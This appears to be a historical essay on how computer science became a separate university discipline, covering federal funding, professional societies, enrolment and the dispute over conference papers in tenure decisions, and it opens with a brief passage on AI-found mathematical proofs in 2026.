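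Valiant's conjecture is an algebraic analogue of P versus NP, which was still open on 3 December 2026. That day, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow called P versus NP the biggest open problem in all of mathematics, now that the Riemann hypothesis had been proved. He believes P and NP are different but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, "by man or machine", because a proof would have to rule out every possible efficient algorithm and nobody has a good approach. A week earlier, Aaronson wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof was not far off. Fortnow had admitted in November that he had not foreseen how soon AI would find proofs at all, which is some reason to discount his pessimism.

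Many of the new results come with proofs checked by a program called Lean, so the questions from 1979 are relevant again. In Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), Bill Gasarch, the blog's other author, worried less about bugs in Lean than about whether people had correctly translated the theorem they wanted into Lean's language. This is the same specification problem, although a theorem is usually much shorter than the requirements for a payroll program. Aaronson now assumes a proof from OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless he hears otherwise, which De Millo, Lipton and Perlis would probably not have expected a mathematician to do.

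The proofs can be hard to understand. One of OpenAI's October results was a proof of the unique games conjecture, which implies that, for many optimisation problems, finding even a slightly better approximation than known methods give is NP-hard. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, told her husband, Aaronson, that the paper was too badly written for anyone to read without help from AI. Fortnow used Claude, Anthropic's model, to produce a clearer version.

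## Money, students and professional societies

American universities created dozens of computer science departments before mathematicians had much respect for the field's theorems, and while its own professors still disagreed about whether it was a science. Intellectual arguments for a separate discipline can't have been the only reason. Computing also attracted federal money and a great many students, which may have mattered more to deans.

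### Federal money before the departments

The US government was paying for computing long before Fein proposed a graduate school. By 1950 it was investing $15 million to $20 million a year, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). Much of this money came from military sponsors who needed a machine for a particular job.

MIT's Whirlwind project began in 1944 as part of a Navy flight simulator. Its leader, Jay Forrester, decided to build a general-purpose digital computer instead, and his estimate of the cost rose from $875,000 to almost $3 million by 1947. In 1949 the project was using nearly 65% of the Office of Naval Research's budget for mathematics. The Navy planned to cut the project's funding sharply, but the Air Force, which needed a computer to track incoming bombers, provided money.

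A university could evidently receive a lot of money for computing without making it a discipline. Whirlwind cost the Navy and the Air Force $17.4 million, more than three times Mellon's gift to Carnegie, but it did not lead to a computer science department. The project did produce magnetic-core memory, which most computers used until the 1970s.

### ARPA's computing office

The Defense Department created its Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) in 1958, after the Soviet satellite Sputnik alarmed the U.S. government. ARPA set up an office for computing research in 1962, and its first head, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, arrived that October. Purdue's department officially began the same month, and Stanford's computing division was already a year old, so ARPA's money can't explain why either was founded.

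Licklider thought computers should help people think and communicate, and he wanted users to work with the machine directly. His office justified its largest early project, Project MAC at MIT, as research on military command and control. The project developed time-sharing, in which a computer switches between users so quickly that each seems to have it to themselves. MIT eventually had 160 terminals around campus, up to 30 of which could be used at once.

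ARPA's way of choosing projects suited systems research. It did not send proposals to outside reviewers. A programme manager, often an academic serving for two years, had to convince only the head of the computing office and the director of ARPA. Robert Taylor, who ran the office from 1966, said he couldn't remember funding one person's work, because individuals could find money elsewhere. He preferred teams, and thought universities rewarded individual projects so heavily that systems research was "most difficult to fund and manage" there.

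The National Science Foundation used outside reviewers, and until 1967 its computing programme was part of its mathematics division. Funding was therefore at stake when Hamming complained that Washington asked mathematicians for advice about computing grants. Systems researchers could get money from ARPA without impressing mathematicians, much as their students could get doctorates without doing so if computer science had its own department.

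ARPA had no duty to spread its money around the country, and it favoured a few strong groups, including those at MIT, Carnegie and Stanford. Its contracts lasted several years, so doctoral students could count on support until they finished their theses. But graduates who took jobs at other universities often could not continue the same research, because ARPA did little to fund it there. The National Research Council thinks this spread ARPA's methods more quickly, because the graduates applied them to other problems.

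### The National Science Foundation

The National Science Foundation's money reached many more universities, but most of it paid for machines. The Foundation had supported computing centres since 1956 so that physicists, chemists and others could do their calculations. Two reports argued for more spending, mainly to give people access to computers. In 1966 a National Academy of Sciences committee under the mathematician J. Barkley Rosser published *Digital Computer Needs in Universities and Colleges*. In 1967 a panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee, under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, called for much wider access for college students.

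The National Science Foundation brought its computing programmes together in an Office of Computing Activities in 1967. The office's head reported directly to the Foundation's director, so computing now had a place in Washington outside mathematics. In the office's first year, though, $11.3 million of its $12.8 million budget went to supporting institutions, mainly to improve computing services. That left $1.5 million for everything else, including research on compilers, algorithms and the theory of computation. From 1968 the office also helped universities start computer science programmes.

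The National Research Council gives these sums:

| Source | Amount | Main recipients |
|---|---|---|
| ARPA's computing office, 1965 | $15 million | Large research groups at a few universities |
| ARPA, for Project MAC, 1963–70 | $25 million | MIT |
| National Science Foundation, for computing facilities, up to 1970 | $66 million | University computing centres across the country |
| National Science Foundation, for education and training, 1968–70 | $12.3 million | Training, new courses and teaching by computer |

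Funding for computing centres may have slightly hurt the case for computing as a discipline, because it paid for the kind of service that led other professors to see computing as a tool. It also enabled research on campuses that could not otherwise have afforded a computer. The Foundation cancelled the centre grants in the 1970s and shifted its focus to education and research.

### Whom the ACM was for

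According to the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), its founders met at Columbia University on 15 September 1947 and at first called it the Eastern Association for Computing Machinery. One of them, Edmund Berkeley, wanted it to bring together mathematicians, engineers, manufacturers, government officials and anyone else interested in computers.

Academics soon had the most influence in the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). It held many of its early conferences at universities and housed attendees in student dormitories, which dismayed industry visitors who had expense accounts. Its *Journal*, founded in 1953, published refereed and mostly theoretical papers. *Communications of the ACM* followed in 1958 with shorter and more practical articles. From 1965, full membership required a four-year degree. By the end of the decade most members worked in industry, but most presidents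 still came from universities or research institutes.

Business programmers had a rival society to the ACM, the Data Processing Management Association, which grew out of an association of machine accountants and had almost 16,000 members in 1962. That year it introduced an examination for a Certificate in Data Processing. Nearly 7,000 people had taken it by the end of 1965, and some large employers recognised it. The ACM's leaders considered warning employers not to rely on such examinations. They also objected to this one being described as "professional", and the rival society removed the word from its literature. These objections were another way of marking off the ACM's field, in this case from business programmers.

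The ACM also had to share the field with the engineers, whose computing group became the IEEE Computer Society. Each society published its own model degree in the 1970s, and neither could claim to represent everyone who taught computing. They cooperated on accreditation, in which an outside body checks that a degree meets an agreed standard. Engineering schools already had such a system. In the mid-1980s the two societies jointly set up the Computing Sciences Accreditation Board so that computer scientists could judge computer science degrees by their own standards. Purdue had opened its department more than twenty years earlier, so accreditation did not cause the separation from engineering.

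In 1965 a proposal to remove "Machinery" from the ACM's name failed. The debate was partly about whom the society was for, and members voted on the name again in 1978. In 1967 Fein wrote to *Communications of the ACM* that the society had a "crisis of identity". Anthony Oettinger, then the ACM's president, replied that it did not.

Special interest groups made the disagreement easier to live with. Each covered one subject, ran its own meetings, and had a share of the ACM's money and power. Theorists could hold the Symposium on Theory of Computing without needing to interest people who managed payroll systems. Even with these groups, the ACM represented only a small share of people working in computing. Haigh (2015), in *The Tears of Donald Knuth*, estimated that the United States had more than 10 million information technology workers, about a hundred times the ACM's membership, and that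 the society's share of them had been falling for half a century.

### The department heads organise

By 1972 about 65 universities had doctoral programmes in computer science, and their graduates had no obvious way to look for academic jobs. Department heads wanted information about salaries, courses and the number of new doctorates. *CRA* (Aspray, 2003), a history of the department heads' association by its former director, reports that the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society had too many other members to give these matters much attention.

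In November 1971, Preston Hammer of Pennsylvania State University called for a winter conference where people could present research and recruit. Marshall Yovits of Ohio State then invited a group of department heads, mostly from the Midwest, to meet in Columbus. Samuel Conte came from Purdue and Joseph Traub from Carnegie Mellon. The group negotiated with the ACM but couldn't agree on how to run the conference, so they organised it themselves with money from the National Science Foundation. The first conference took place in Columbus in 1973. An earlier account, Aspray (1998), in *Computing Research Association*, gives March 1972, but the heads would then have had to meet, negotiate unsuccessfully with the ACM and find a sponsor within four months of Hammer's call.

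The conference did better than expected, and the ACM became interested again. The ACM ran it jointly with the heads for a few years and then alone. It ended the conference in the 1990s, after the special interest groups' own conferences had drawn too many people away.

Department heads had meanwhile formed the Computer Science Board, with three quarters of its seats for universities and the rest for industry. They kept a list, named after Forsythe, of departments that granted doctorates, and from 1974 they met every other summer at Snowbird, a resort in Utah. The board also took over an annual count of new doctorates that Orrin Taulbee of the University of Pittsburgh had begun in 1970. Before this count, heads who told their deans that there were too few computer scientists to hire had little evidence beyond anecdotes.

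Lobbying took much longer to organise. Physicists, chemists and biologists had representatives in Washington who helped them get larger research budgets, and computer scientists complained throughout the 1980s that they had none. In 1988 department heads agreed that each department should pay annual dues, up to $5,000 for the largest, to employ a permanent staff. The office opened in 1989, and the board became the Computing Research Association. It later helped pass the High Performance Computing Act, which authorised federal spending on computing research for more than a decade. The association also advised departments about tenure, but it came far too late to help create the first departments.

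### Students arrive faster than professors

Employers badly needed programmers in the 1960s. By one estimate from the time, 100,000 were working in the United States and at least 50,000 more were needed immediately. Universities supplied few of them. IBM gave programming training to 100,000 people in 1966 alone, although many can't have become full-time programmers. The System Development Corporation, which wrote software for the country's air defences, had trained more than 10,000 people by 1963, and 6,000 of them had left for other businesses. The National Research Council quotes a participant who said that the company saw part of its role as being "a university for programmers" and did not try to outbid other employers.

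A shortage of programmers therefore did not have to produce computer science departments. It made them popular once they existed. Rice and Rosen give these numbers for first-year students at Purdue who chose computer science as their major:

| Year of entry | Students |
|---|---|
| 1970–74 | 80–100 a year |
| 1975–77 | 150 a year |
| 1978 | 200 |
| 1979 | 300 |
| Autumn 1981 | More than 500 |
| 1985 | A little over 300 |

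Purdue's computer science department became fully independent in 1969, when it still had few majors, so their numbers can't have been the reason for its independence. At the peak of student interest, a national survey found that 9% of high school graduates wanted to study computer science. If that share had lasted, the subject would have had as many students as all of engineering.

The university offered the department more posts, but the department could not fill the ones it had, so Rice and Rosen call the offer "completely safe". The department made classes larger instead. About 150 students took the final-year course in numerical analysis, which had one half-time grader, and more than 80 took the first graduate course on compilers, which had none. When a professor asked for a secretary in 1983, the head of the department agreed at once, provided the professor could find space for a desk,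 but there was no room for one.

Computer scientists spent the 1960s trying to get control over appointments. Those at Purdue had that control by the late 1970s but could not find enough people to appoint.

### The Feldman report

The shortage was worst in experimental computer science, in which researchers build systems or programs and learn from how they behave. A theorist needed paper and an office, but someone designing an operating system needed a machine, technicians and space. The university's computing centre was seldom suitable for experiments because other people needed its computer to keep working. Purdue's department did not get its own general-purpose computer until 1978.

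In November of that year the National Science Foundation held a workshop in Washington on the problem, after inviting comments from every American department that awarded doctorates in computer science. The resulting report, *Rejuvenating Experimental Computer Science*, by Bell, Galler and colleagues, appeared in September 1979. It is usually called the Feldman report, after one of its editors, Jerome Feldman, who had been one of Carnegie's first two doctoral graduates in computing. It described a crisis of staff and equipment. Three of the six listed co-authors worked for computer or telephone companies, which were hiring many of the people that universities needed.

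Industry could easily outbid the universities. The National Academies put the revenues of the American computer and software industry at more than $45 billion in 1979, growing by over 15% a year, and urged more universities to bring their computing facilities up to the industrial standard. In 1981 Peter Denning, then head of Purdue's department, published "Eating our Seed Corn". According to a later account by the Computing Research Association, he used Taulbee's figures to predict that the supply of new doctorates would fall because so many graduates were going to industry instead of staying to teach the next ones. Denning left Purdue in 1983, when the department lost several important professors.

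The Feldman report had some effect. *What Is Experimental Computer Science* describes new National Science Foundation programmes for research centres, new researchers, and joint work between universities and companies. Manufacturers gave selected departments modest cash grants and discounts on equipment. But experts, including reviewers of software engineering proposals, disagreed about what counted as experimental. Newell and Simon had called every new program an experiment, a definition too broad to give officials much help in choosing between programs.

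At Purdue the crisis ended in 1985, when the department moved into a renovated building and the number of new majors fell. The department's research funding rose from $447,000 in 1980 to $3.6 million in 1989. Computer science departments had become independent of mathematicians and engineers, but according to the National Research Council, the federal government supplied the vast majority of university research money in computing nationwide.

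### How historians explain the separation

Haigh writes that trained historians have produced little work on computer science itself. He knew of no American computer science department that had hired or promoted anyone for studying the field's history. Much of the evidence therefore comes from participants such as Rice and Rosen, who may remember the arguments they won better than the funding that made their success possible.

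In 2000 William Aspray, a historian who had been running the Computing Research Association, examined whether American universities that entered computing in the 1940s gained a competitive advantage. Harvard and Pennsylvania give good reason to doubt that they did. Both had famous early machines, but Pennsylvania lost its chief designers and Harvard never built up enough permanent posts. Stanford did not own a computer until 1953 and Carnegie's computation centre dates from 1956, yet both had departments by 1965 and received substantial support from ARPA. An early start seems to have mattered less than funding and academic posts in the 1960s, when universities were expanding. Aspray also stressed that computing took people and subject matter from mathematics, engineering, psychology and business, which helps explain why older departments resisted it.

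Nathan Ensmenger, another historian, pays more attention to the labour market. Academic computer scientists emphasised algorithms and theory to win over colleagues who thought of them as technicians. This succeeded in universities but made their graduates less attractive to businesses, which mostly wanted programs that worked and arrived on time. On this view, computer scientists made the discipline theoretical partly to gain status, and this disadvantaged people with practical experience.

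When the sponsors of the data processing certificate began to enforce a requirement for certain college courses, applications fell by more than 85%. In 1970 they announced that candidates would soon need a bachelor's degree, and the head of a Tennessee chapter complained that he and about a third of his members had become ineligible. It is harder to know how many women such rules excluded. Only fragmentary data support the popular claim that women made up 30% to 50% of programmers in the 1950s or 1960s before men pushed them out. Some early programmers had been clerical workers or had done wartime calculations by hand, and a degree requirement would have been a particular obstacle to women who had entered that way.

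Ensmenger's account explains why professors talked about theory better than it explains why universities gave them departments. Matti Tedre's histories focus on ideas instead, especially the changing meanings of theory, science and engineering. These ideas affected whom departments hired and what they taught. But Denning and colleagues opened their 1989 report by saying that the old debate about whether computing was a science continued. More than 100 departments were awarding doctorates by then, so universities had created them before the debate was settled.

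Resources probably explain most of how quickly departments spread. Federal grants and student numbers made a new department easier to pay for, and it was much easier to accept when it did not take posts from an old one. Resources explain the separation itself much less well. ARPA supported MIT, Carnegie and Stanford generously, but MIT kept computing in the same department as electrical engineering while the other two separated it. The difference came from local disputes over appointments and degrees, and from whether anyone already in charge was willing to accommodate computing. Argument mattered most in those disputes, because a dean with money for new posts still had to decide who should fill them.

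### Falling enrolment in 2025 and 2026

Student demand has risen and fallen several times since the 1980s. At Purdue, enrolment surged for a second time in 1996. For more than a decade before 2025, American students saw computer science as one of the safest degrees for getting a job. In autumn 2025, enrolment in computer and information science fell at every level. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Clearinghouse Enrollment Insights Series* shows declines ranging from 3.6% among undergraduates at colleges that mainly award two-year degrees to 14% among graduate students. Fortune (2026) reported that undergraduate enrolment in the subject at four-year institutions was 8.4% lower in spring 2026 than a year earlier.

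Total college enrolment grew by 1% in autumn 2025, and undergraduate enrolment rose again in spring 2026, so computing stood out for shrinking, as the National Student Clearinghouse's *Computer Science Enrollment Is Cooling* noted. These figures can't show why students chose other subjects.

Purdue's entering class fell from more than 500 to a little over 300 in the early 1980s. The department was relieved, because it had unfilled posts and no room for more desks. A department that hired enough professors for the recent boom has less reason to welcome such a drop.

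## Conference papers and the dispute over tenure credit

By the 1970s many computer science departments could choose whom to hire, but colleagues from other fields still reviewed their tenure cases and were used to counting journal articles. Many computer scientists had published few, because their field had moved to conference-first publication, treating reviewed conference papers rather than journal articles as the main record of research. Moshe Vardi, then editor-in-chief of *Communications of the ACM*, wrote in a May 2009 editorial that he knew of no other scientific community that did this. *Conferences vs. journals in computing research* (Dupuis, 2009) reprints much of the editorial.

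### How a conference chooses its papers

In most fields a conference is a place to talk about work that will appear in a journal later. A selective computing conference also decides what to publish. A committee of computer scientists described the process at the leading systems conferences in the National Research Council's *Academic Careers for Experimental Computer Scientists and Engineers* (1994):

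1. The organisers appoint a programme committee of respected researchers and set a deadline six or seven months before the conference.
2. Authors send in a paper or a long summary, often of no more than 5,000 to 7,500 words.
3. Each submission gets at least four reviews. Members of the programme committee do at least half of the reviewing and outside experts do the rest.
4. The committee compares the submissions with one another and rejects most of them.
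5. At some conferences, a committee member called a shepherd works with the authors of a promising but flawed paper and checks the revised version.
6. The authors give a talk of 20 to 30 minutes, and everyone who attends gets a copy of the papers.

One year the main conference on computer architecture received 209 papers and averaged 4.4 reviews for each, or about 920 reviews in all.

A journal editor usually asked three outside referees to review a paper and sometimes heard from only two. The editor could demand changes and send the revision back to the same referees, which happened with about half of the papers in two leading ACM journals. Journal referees mostly asked whether the results were right and whether the weaknesses could be fixed. Conference reviewers paid more attention to whether the work was important and timely. They had no time to supervise a thorough revision, so they often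 rejected strong papers with flaws that a journal editor would have asked the authors to fix.

Very large conferences need more layers of review. NeurIPS, one of the main conferences on machine learning, received 9,122 submissions in 2021. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 8,000 unpaid reviewers read them without knowing who the authors were. The authors had a week to answer the reviews before the reviewers discussed each paper. Then 708 area chairs recommended decisions, 95 senior area chairs compared these recommendations across the conference, and four programme chairs made the final decisions. The process took four months, and the conference accepted 25.6% of the papers.

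### Two or three years in the queue

Computer scientists turned to conferences partly because their journals were slow. In *Roots of Publication Delay*, published in Communications of the ACM, former ACM president Peter Denning recalled that in the late 1960s the society's two research journals took 12 to 18 months to decide on a paper and at least as long again to print it. The ACM was almost broke and couldn't afford more pages. Researchers could publish much sooner through the conferences of the special interest groups, and by the 1980s some of these conferences were asking the ACM to call them "refereed" instead of "reviewed".

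In 1994 the leading journals still averaged more than two years from submission to publication. Editors were only partly to blame. Denning cited studies by Robert Ashenhurst and John Rice that found authors often took a long time to revise. Rice also calculated that an average paper needs four referees, so somebody who publishes three journal papers a year should write twelve reviews in return, though most researchers complained about doing half that many.

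Vardi argued in *Revisiting the Publication Culture in Computing Research* that slow journals and the preference for conferences reinforced each other. Conferences have sharp deadlines and journals do not, so reviewers do their conference reviews first and put off their journal reviews. This slows the journals, which gives authors another reason to prefer conferences.

Conferences had advantages for this kind of work, apart from their speed. Unlike a proof, an operating system is not complete on paper, and other researchers often have to run a system to tell whether it is any good. The National Research Council's committee thought that nothing was more exacting than the system itself, because it has to work. Preparing research software for outside users could take a person-year of fixing bugs and writing documentation, none of which produced an article. At a conference, builders could show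 their systems to most of the people who cared about the work. This is a good argument for talks and demonstrations, but a weaker one for treating a short paper, written to a deadline, as the final account of several years' work.

### Tenure for inventing the mouse

The National Science Foundation asked for the 1994 study because it was concerned that universities might be evaluating experimental computer scientists in ways that did not suit their work. Fifteen years earlier, the Feldman report had warned of a crisis in experimental computer science.

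Lawrence Snyder of the University of Washington, who chaired the committee, asked about 20 computer scientists whether a professor should get tenure for inventing the mouse. The mouse was original, it measurably improved on what people had used before, and by then it was widely used. Experimentalists tended to say yes and theoreticians no.

The committee also ran a larger survey in the summer of 1992. It had no list of experimental computer scientists, so it wrote to half a dozen and asked each for five more names, then asked those people the same, and continued this way for about ten weeks. This produced nearly 1,250 names. The committee sent a questionnaire to the 900 or so people whom at least two others had mentioned, and the National Research Council reports that about 220 replied, from about 90 departments.

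A substantial majority of respondents said that conferences were the best way to influence other researchers. A large majority said that journals were much better for gaining recognition from their university, mostly because administrators gave them more weight. Very few thought journals had more prestige within the field. Many young professors had changed their research as a result, and several had moved towards theory, where journal articles were easier to produce. One assistant professor expected the university to ignore their most substantial contributions and grant tenure for more conventional work, and compared this to "a split personality".

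This is strong evidence of what young professors believed, but not of how tenure committees voted. The committee admitted that dissatisfied people were probably more likely to reply, and it did not try to document cases in which a university had treated an experimentalist unfairly. The beliefs still did some damage if they led people to drop the projects they thought most important.

Some of the pressure came from inside computer science. One assistant professor at a large public university said many people in the department seemed to accept only theorems and proofs as arguments. The committee illustrated the disagreement with an invented text editor. Its designer has found new ways to make editing easier, but the program displays text with a method that would be slow for 100,000 characters. A theorist complains that faster methods are well known. The designer answers that no screen will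 ever show more than 10,000 characters, so the slow method is good enough. Purdue's systems students had struggled with examinations that mathematicians wrote, and 25 years later some systems professors felt they faced a milder form of the same problem in their own departments.

The committee wanted universities to give papers in well-refereed conference proceedings as much weight as journal articles. It said that an outstanding experimentalist might come up for tenure with fewer publications than other candidates, mostly conference papers, and before any of their doctoral students had finished. It wanted universities to judge such candidates by whether they had built something that changed how others worked. It also wanted letters from researchers in industry to carry the same weight as letters from equally qualified academics.

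### What the 1999 memo told universities to count

The Computing Research Association (CRA), founded by the heads of computer science departments, condensed this advice into a document short enough to show a dean. Snyder wrote *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure* with David Patterson of Berkeley and Jeffrey Ullman of Stanford, and CRA's board approved it in August 1999.

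In their memo, Patterson, Snyder and Ullman started from Frederick Brooks's remark that a fact about nature is a contribution however small it is, but anybody can make a new program, so its creator has to show that it is better than what existed before. They concluded that a tenure committee should find out what the candidate's idea was, whether it caused the improvement, and how much the improvement mattered. They thought the best evidence would be letters from people who knew the work closely, including competitors, users and researchers in companies. Some universities refused letters from outside academia, which the three called a serious handicap for the field.

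They carefully qualified their use of numbers, noting that downloads and web visits could indicate influence but that a company's programmers can write widely used software without having a new idea. Their argument for conferences was less careful. They wrote that the best conferences were inferior to the best journals only in their page limits and in leaving little time to polish a paper, and that "in those dimensions that count most, conferences are superior". One of their reasons was that conference papers got four or five reviews and journal papers two or three. This comparison ignores the depth of the reviews and leaves out the second round of refereeing, which the 1994 committee had considered the journals' main advantage. They also gave the journals' delay as one to two years, a figure more favorable to journals than the one in the 1994 study they cited, which had said more than two.

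The memo gave departments an official document to attach to tenure cases. Florida State University's computer science department included it in an appendix to background material its dean had requested, to help people from other fields read its candidates' files. The University of Alaska Fairbanks' *Justification of CS Unit Criteria* cited the memo and argued that evaluations had to include all peer-reviewed publications.

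Denning wrote in 2010 that tenure councils accepted the argument for giving conference papers the most weight, because the leading conferences were more selective than the corresponding journals and their papers were cited more. Vardi also thought the memo had made conference publication legitimate and conferences had become more dominant since. But he dated their dominance to the early 1980s, so the memo mostly helped computer scientists explain an existing practice. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, observed in 2009 that some universities still insisted on journal papers. Nobody seems to have compared tenure decisions from before and after 1999. In 2024 the association's board set up another group to examine hiring, promotion and tenure, this time in companies and government laboratories as well as universities, and published the group's advice as CRA's *Hiring and Promotion Guidance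 for Computing Researchers* (2025).

### Conferences and journals by citations

A chemist on a tenure committee might reasonably want evidence beyond computer scientists' defense of their own publishing habits. Freyne, Coyle and colleagues (2009) tried to provide some in *A Quantitative Evaluation of the Relative Status of Journal and Conference Publications*. They counted citations to papers from computing conferences and from journals, using Google Scholar because it covers both, and compared the conferences with journals at different levels of a standard ranking.

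Papers at leading conferences had about as much impact as papers in mid-ranking journals, and more than papers in the bottom half of the ranking. A university that ignored conference papers would therefore miss much significant work. But the result doesn't support the memo's stronger claim that conferences are superior. It may still fit Denning's remark about citations, since he compared conferences with the journals in their own specialities. A conference on operating systems could easily have more impact than the journal on operating systems without matching the best journals in all of computing.

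Freyne and colleagues also found that a conference's rejection rate was a poor guide to how often people cited its papers. This is a problem for departments because a low acceptance rate is the easiest evidence to give someone outside the field, such as a historian. The 1994 committee had already warned against relying on acceptance rates. A conference that takes 30 of 100 good submissions may well publish better papers than one that takes 50 of 200 weaker ones.

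### The complaints of 2009

Ten years after the memo, prominent computer scientists began to argue that winning tenure credit for conference papers had been a mistake. Vardi asked in an editorial whether computing was driving on the wrong side of the "publication road". He thought programme committees worked under too much pressure to referee papers carefully, and that people called conferences "refereed" mainly to satisfy tenure committees. Authors were supposed to follow up with a full journal paper, but few did. Speed was no longer a good argument for conferences either, because physicists put their papers in an online archive at once, and *Science* typically reached a decision in two months, faster than a computing conference.

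Fortnow agreed, and went further in a column for Communications of the ACM that August. He thought conferences had made sense for a young, fast-growing field with no publishing traditions. But by the 1980s the main conferences could no longer accept most of the qualified papers, so researchers founded new ones to take the rest. Theoretical computer science alone had about a dozen conferences in the United States. Few people had the time or money to go to a conference where they were not presenting, so the meetings no longer brought the field together.

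Fortnow also thought the system produced timid research. Committee members settled difficult cases by consensus, which favoured safe technical papers over strange new ones. Authors wrote for the next deadline and published as soon as they had just enough for acceptance. He pointed out that the top theory conferences had initially rejected, or never published, nearly half of the papers that won the Gödel Prize, which honours outstanding journal papers in theoretical computer science. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because some authors may never have submitted their winning papers to these conferences.

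He proposed that online archives spread results quickly, journals judge them, and conferences meet less often and let people present any reasonable paper without publishing it. He wanted the Computing Research Association to withdraw its support for the existing system. *Publishing Quarks* (2009), a column in the association's newsletter, had argued for something similar that March and called for journals to become the field's lasting archive again.

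Theorists and systems researchers had somewhat different complaints. An anonymous theorist who replied to Dupuis's post said that reviewers for FOCS and STOC, the two main theory conferences, had no time to check long proofs and judged them by whether the argument sounded plausible and who had written it. The theorist knew of half a dozen seriously mistaken papers that their authors still listed with pride. Other readers of the post, from fields such as computational linguistics, considered conference reviewing as strict as any they had met in journals. Systems researchers worried more about the volume of submissions. The viewpoint *Program Committee Overload in Systems* described major conferences as overwhelmed, and Grudin, in *Technology, Conferences and Community*, noted that one critic had called the loss of participants a "death spiral".

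An analysis that Wadler (2012), in *Conference reviewing considered harmful*, shared on his blog suggests why the volume kept rising. Suppose a few papers are far better than the rest, and the rest are nearly equal. Reviewers can pick out the few, but their choices among the others depend largely on who happens to read them. An author with an ordinary paper should then submit it early and keep trying. If it has a one-in-three chance each time, the chance that at least one of three conferences accepts it is

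1 − (2/3)<sup>3</sup> = 19/27

or about 70%. The author has not improved the paper, and three committees have had to read it.

### Barak's defence

Boaz Barak, a theorist who had run the FOCS programme committee and edited for the *Journal of the ACM*, knew both systems from the inside. Barak (2016), in *Computer Science should stay young*, accepted many of the criticisms but thought most of them applied to any kind of peer review. If researchers write *X* papers a year and are willing to spend *Y* hours reviewing, each paper gets

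*Y* / *X*

hours on average, whoever publishes it. Barak had never met a reviewer who wished to spend more time refereeing but could not because of a conference deadline. Moving everything to journals would therefore not make the reviews any more careful. It might make them less efficient, because a journal editor has to chase reviewers separately for every paper, while a programme committee agrees in advance to read a whole batch. Barak estimated that it would have taken him decades as an editor to handle the papers he had dealt with in six months for FOCS.

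The formula is right, but *X* also depends on the publication system. A paper that three conferences reject needs three sets of reviewers, whereas a journal that asks for changes can send the revision to reviewers who already know the paper. The difference may not be large, because, as Denning pointed out, authors also try one journal after another.

Barak's argument about power is harder to answer. Conference committees change every year and often include people who have recently finished their doctorates, whereas a journal's board is older and stays in place. An author rejected by a conference can try again the next year with different judges, but one whose work a journal's board dislikes may have to wait years for the board to change. Barak also thought that conference-first publication had taught computer scientists to give better talks, and that he could learn a result's main ideas faster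 from a talk than from a paper.

In *Scalable Conferences*, Vardi reported that the number of papers ACM conferences published each year doubled from 6,000 to 12,000 between 2002 and 2012. The number of conferences also doubled, from about 80 to almost 160, so the average conference stayed at around 75 papers. Vardi suggested holding fewer, larger conferences. He also liked Doug Terry's proposal that conferences accept any paper that adds to knowledge and let the field decide later how important it is.

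### Two committees, the same papers

In 2014 the programme chairs of NeurIPS measured how arbitrary the conference's decisions were. They split the reviewers into two committees at random and had both independently judge about 10% of that year's 1,678 submissions (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). Authors answered each set of reviews separately, and the conference accepted a paper if either committee recommended it. Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with over five times as many papers, without telling the reviewers.

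| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted, or the authors withdrew | 101 | 580 |
| Share of papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Share of one committee's acceptances that the other rejected | 49% | 51% |

The disagreement rate did not surprise the organisers, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who had predicted 25% and 20%. Most of the alarm was about the last row, which shows that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected by different reviewers. The committees agreed on most papers overall because both rejected most submissions.

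It helps to compare this with drawing lots. In 2021 the average committee accepted 22.7% of the papers in the experiment. Two committees choosing at random at that rate would disagree on

2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35.1%

of the papers, and each would reject 77.3% of the other's choices. The real committees did clearly better, though they were still a long way from perfect agreement. A paper that one committee had rejected had a 14.9% chance with the other, compared with about 49% for a paper that one committee had accepted. Acceptance by NeurIPS therefore says quite a lot about a paper, but one acceptance says little about its author. Imagine sixteen equally good candidates for tenure, each with four papers that have an even chance. On average, one of them will have all four accepted and another will have none.

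Being more selective would increase the role of chance. NeurIPS picks a small number of papers for talks or special mention. In 2021 the two committees would have picked 29 and 25 of the duplicated papers, and they agreed on three. Departments that treat low acceptance rates as a sign of quality are relying on the decisions where chance matters most.

Cortes and Lawrence traced much of the disagreement to differences of opinion. They treated the score that reviewer *j* gave to paper *i* as a sum of three parts:

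*y*<sub>*ij*</sub> = *f*<sub>*i*</sub> + *b*<sub>*j*</sub> + *ε*<sub>*ij*</sub>

Here *f* is the quality that all reviewers see in the paper, *b* is how generous the reviewer is in general, and *ε* is that reviewer's own view of that paper. From about 6,000 scores, Cortes and Lawrence estimated the variances of the three parts at 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. The organisers can correct for generosity, and about half of the remaining variance is shared judgement and half is personal opinion. When Cortes and Lawrence simulated a conference with three such reviewers for each paper, the two committees agreed on a little over 60% of acceptances. That is higher than the roughly 50% they observed in 2014, but with so few accepted papers, the true figure for that year could have been between 38% and slightly above 60%.

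In 2021, the chairs showed the people in charge of the disputed papers what the other committee had written. In 48% of the replies, they said the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement, in 45% they stood by their own decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. Sometimes one committee had found a faulty proof, or an earlier paper with the same idea, that the other had missed.

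The 2021 experiment may have exaggerated the disagreement, because some authors wrote careful answers only to the reviewers who seemed more likely to accept, which may have lowered the other copy's chances. But the conference had grown more than fivefold between the two experiments and their results were very similar, so up to 2021 there was no sign that size had made its decisions more random.

### What became of the rejected papers

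Agreement between the committees would not prove that they were right, because two committees that accepted the papers with the longest reference lists would also agree perfectly. Cortes and Lawrence therefore checked how many citations the 2014 papers had received after seven years.

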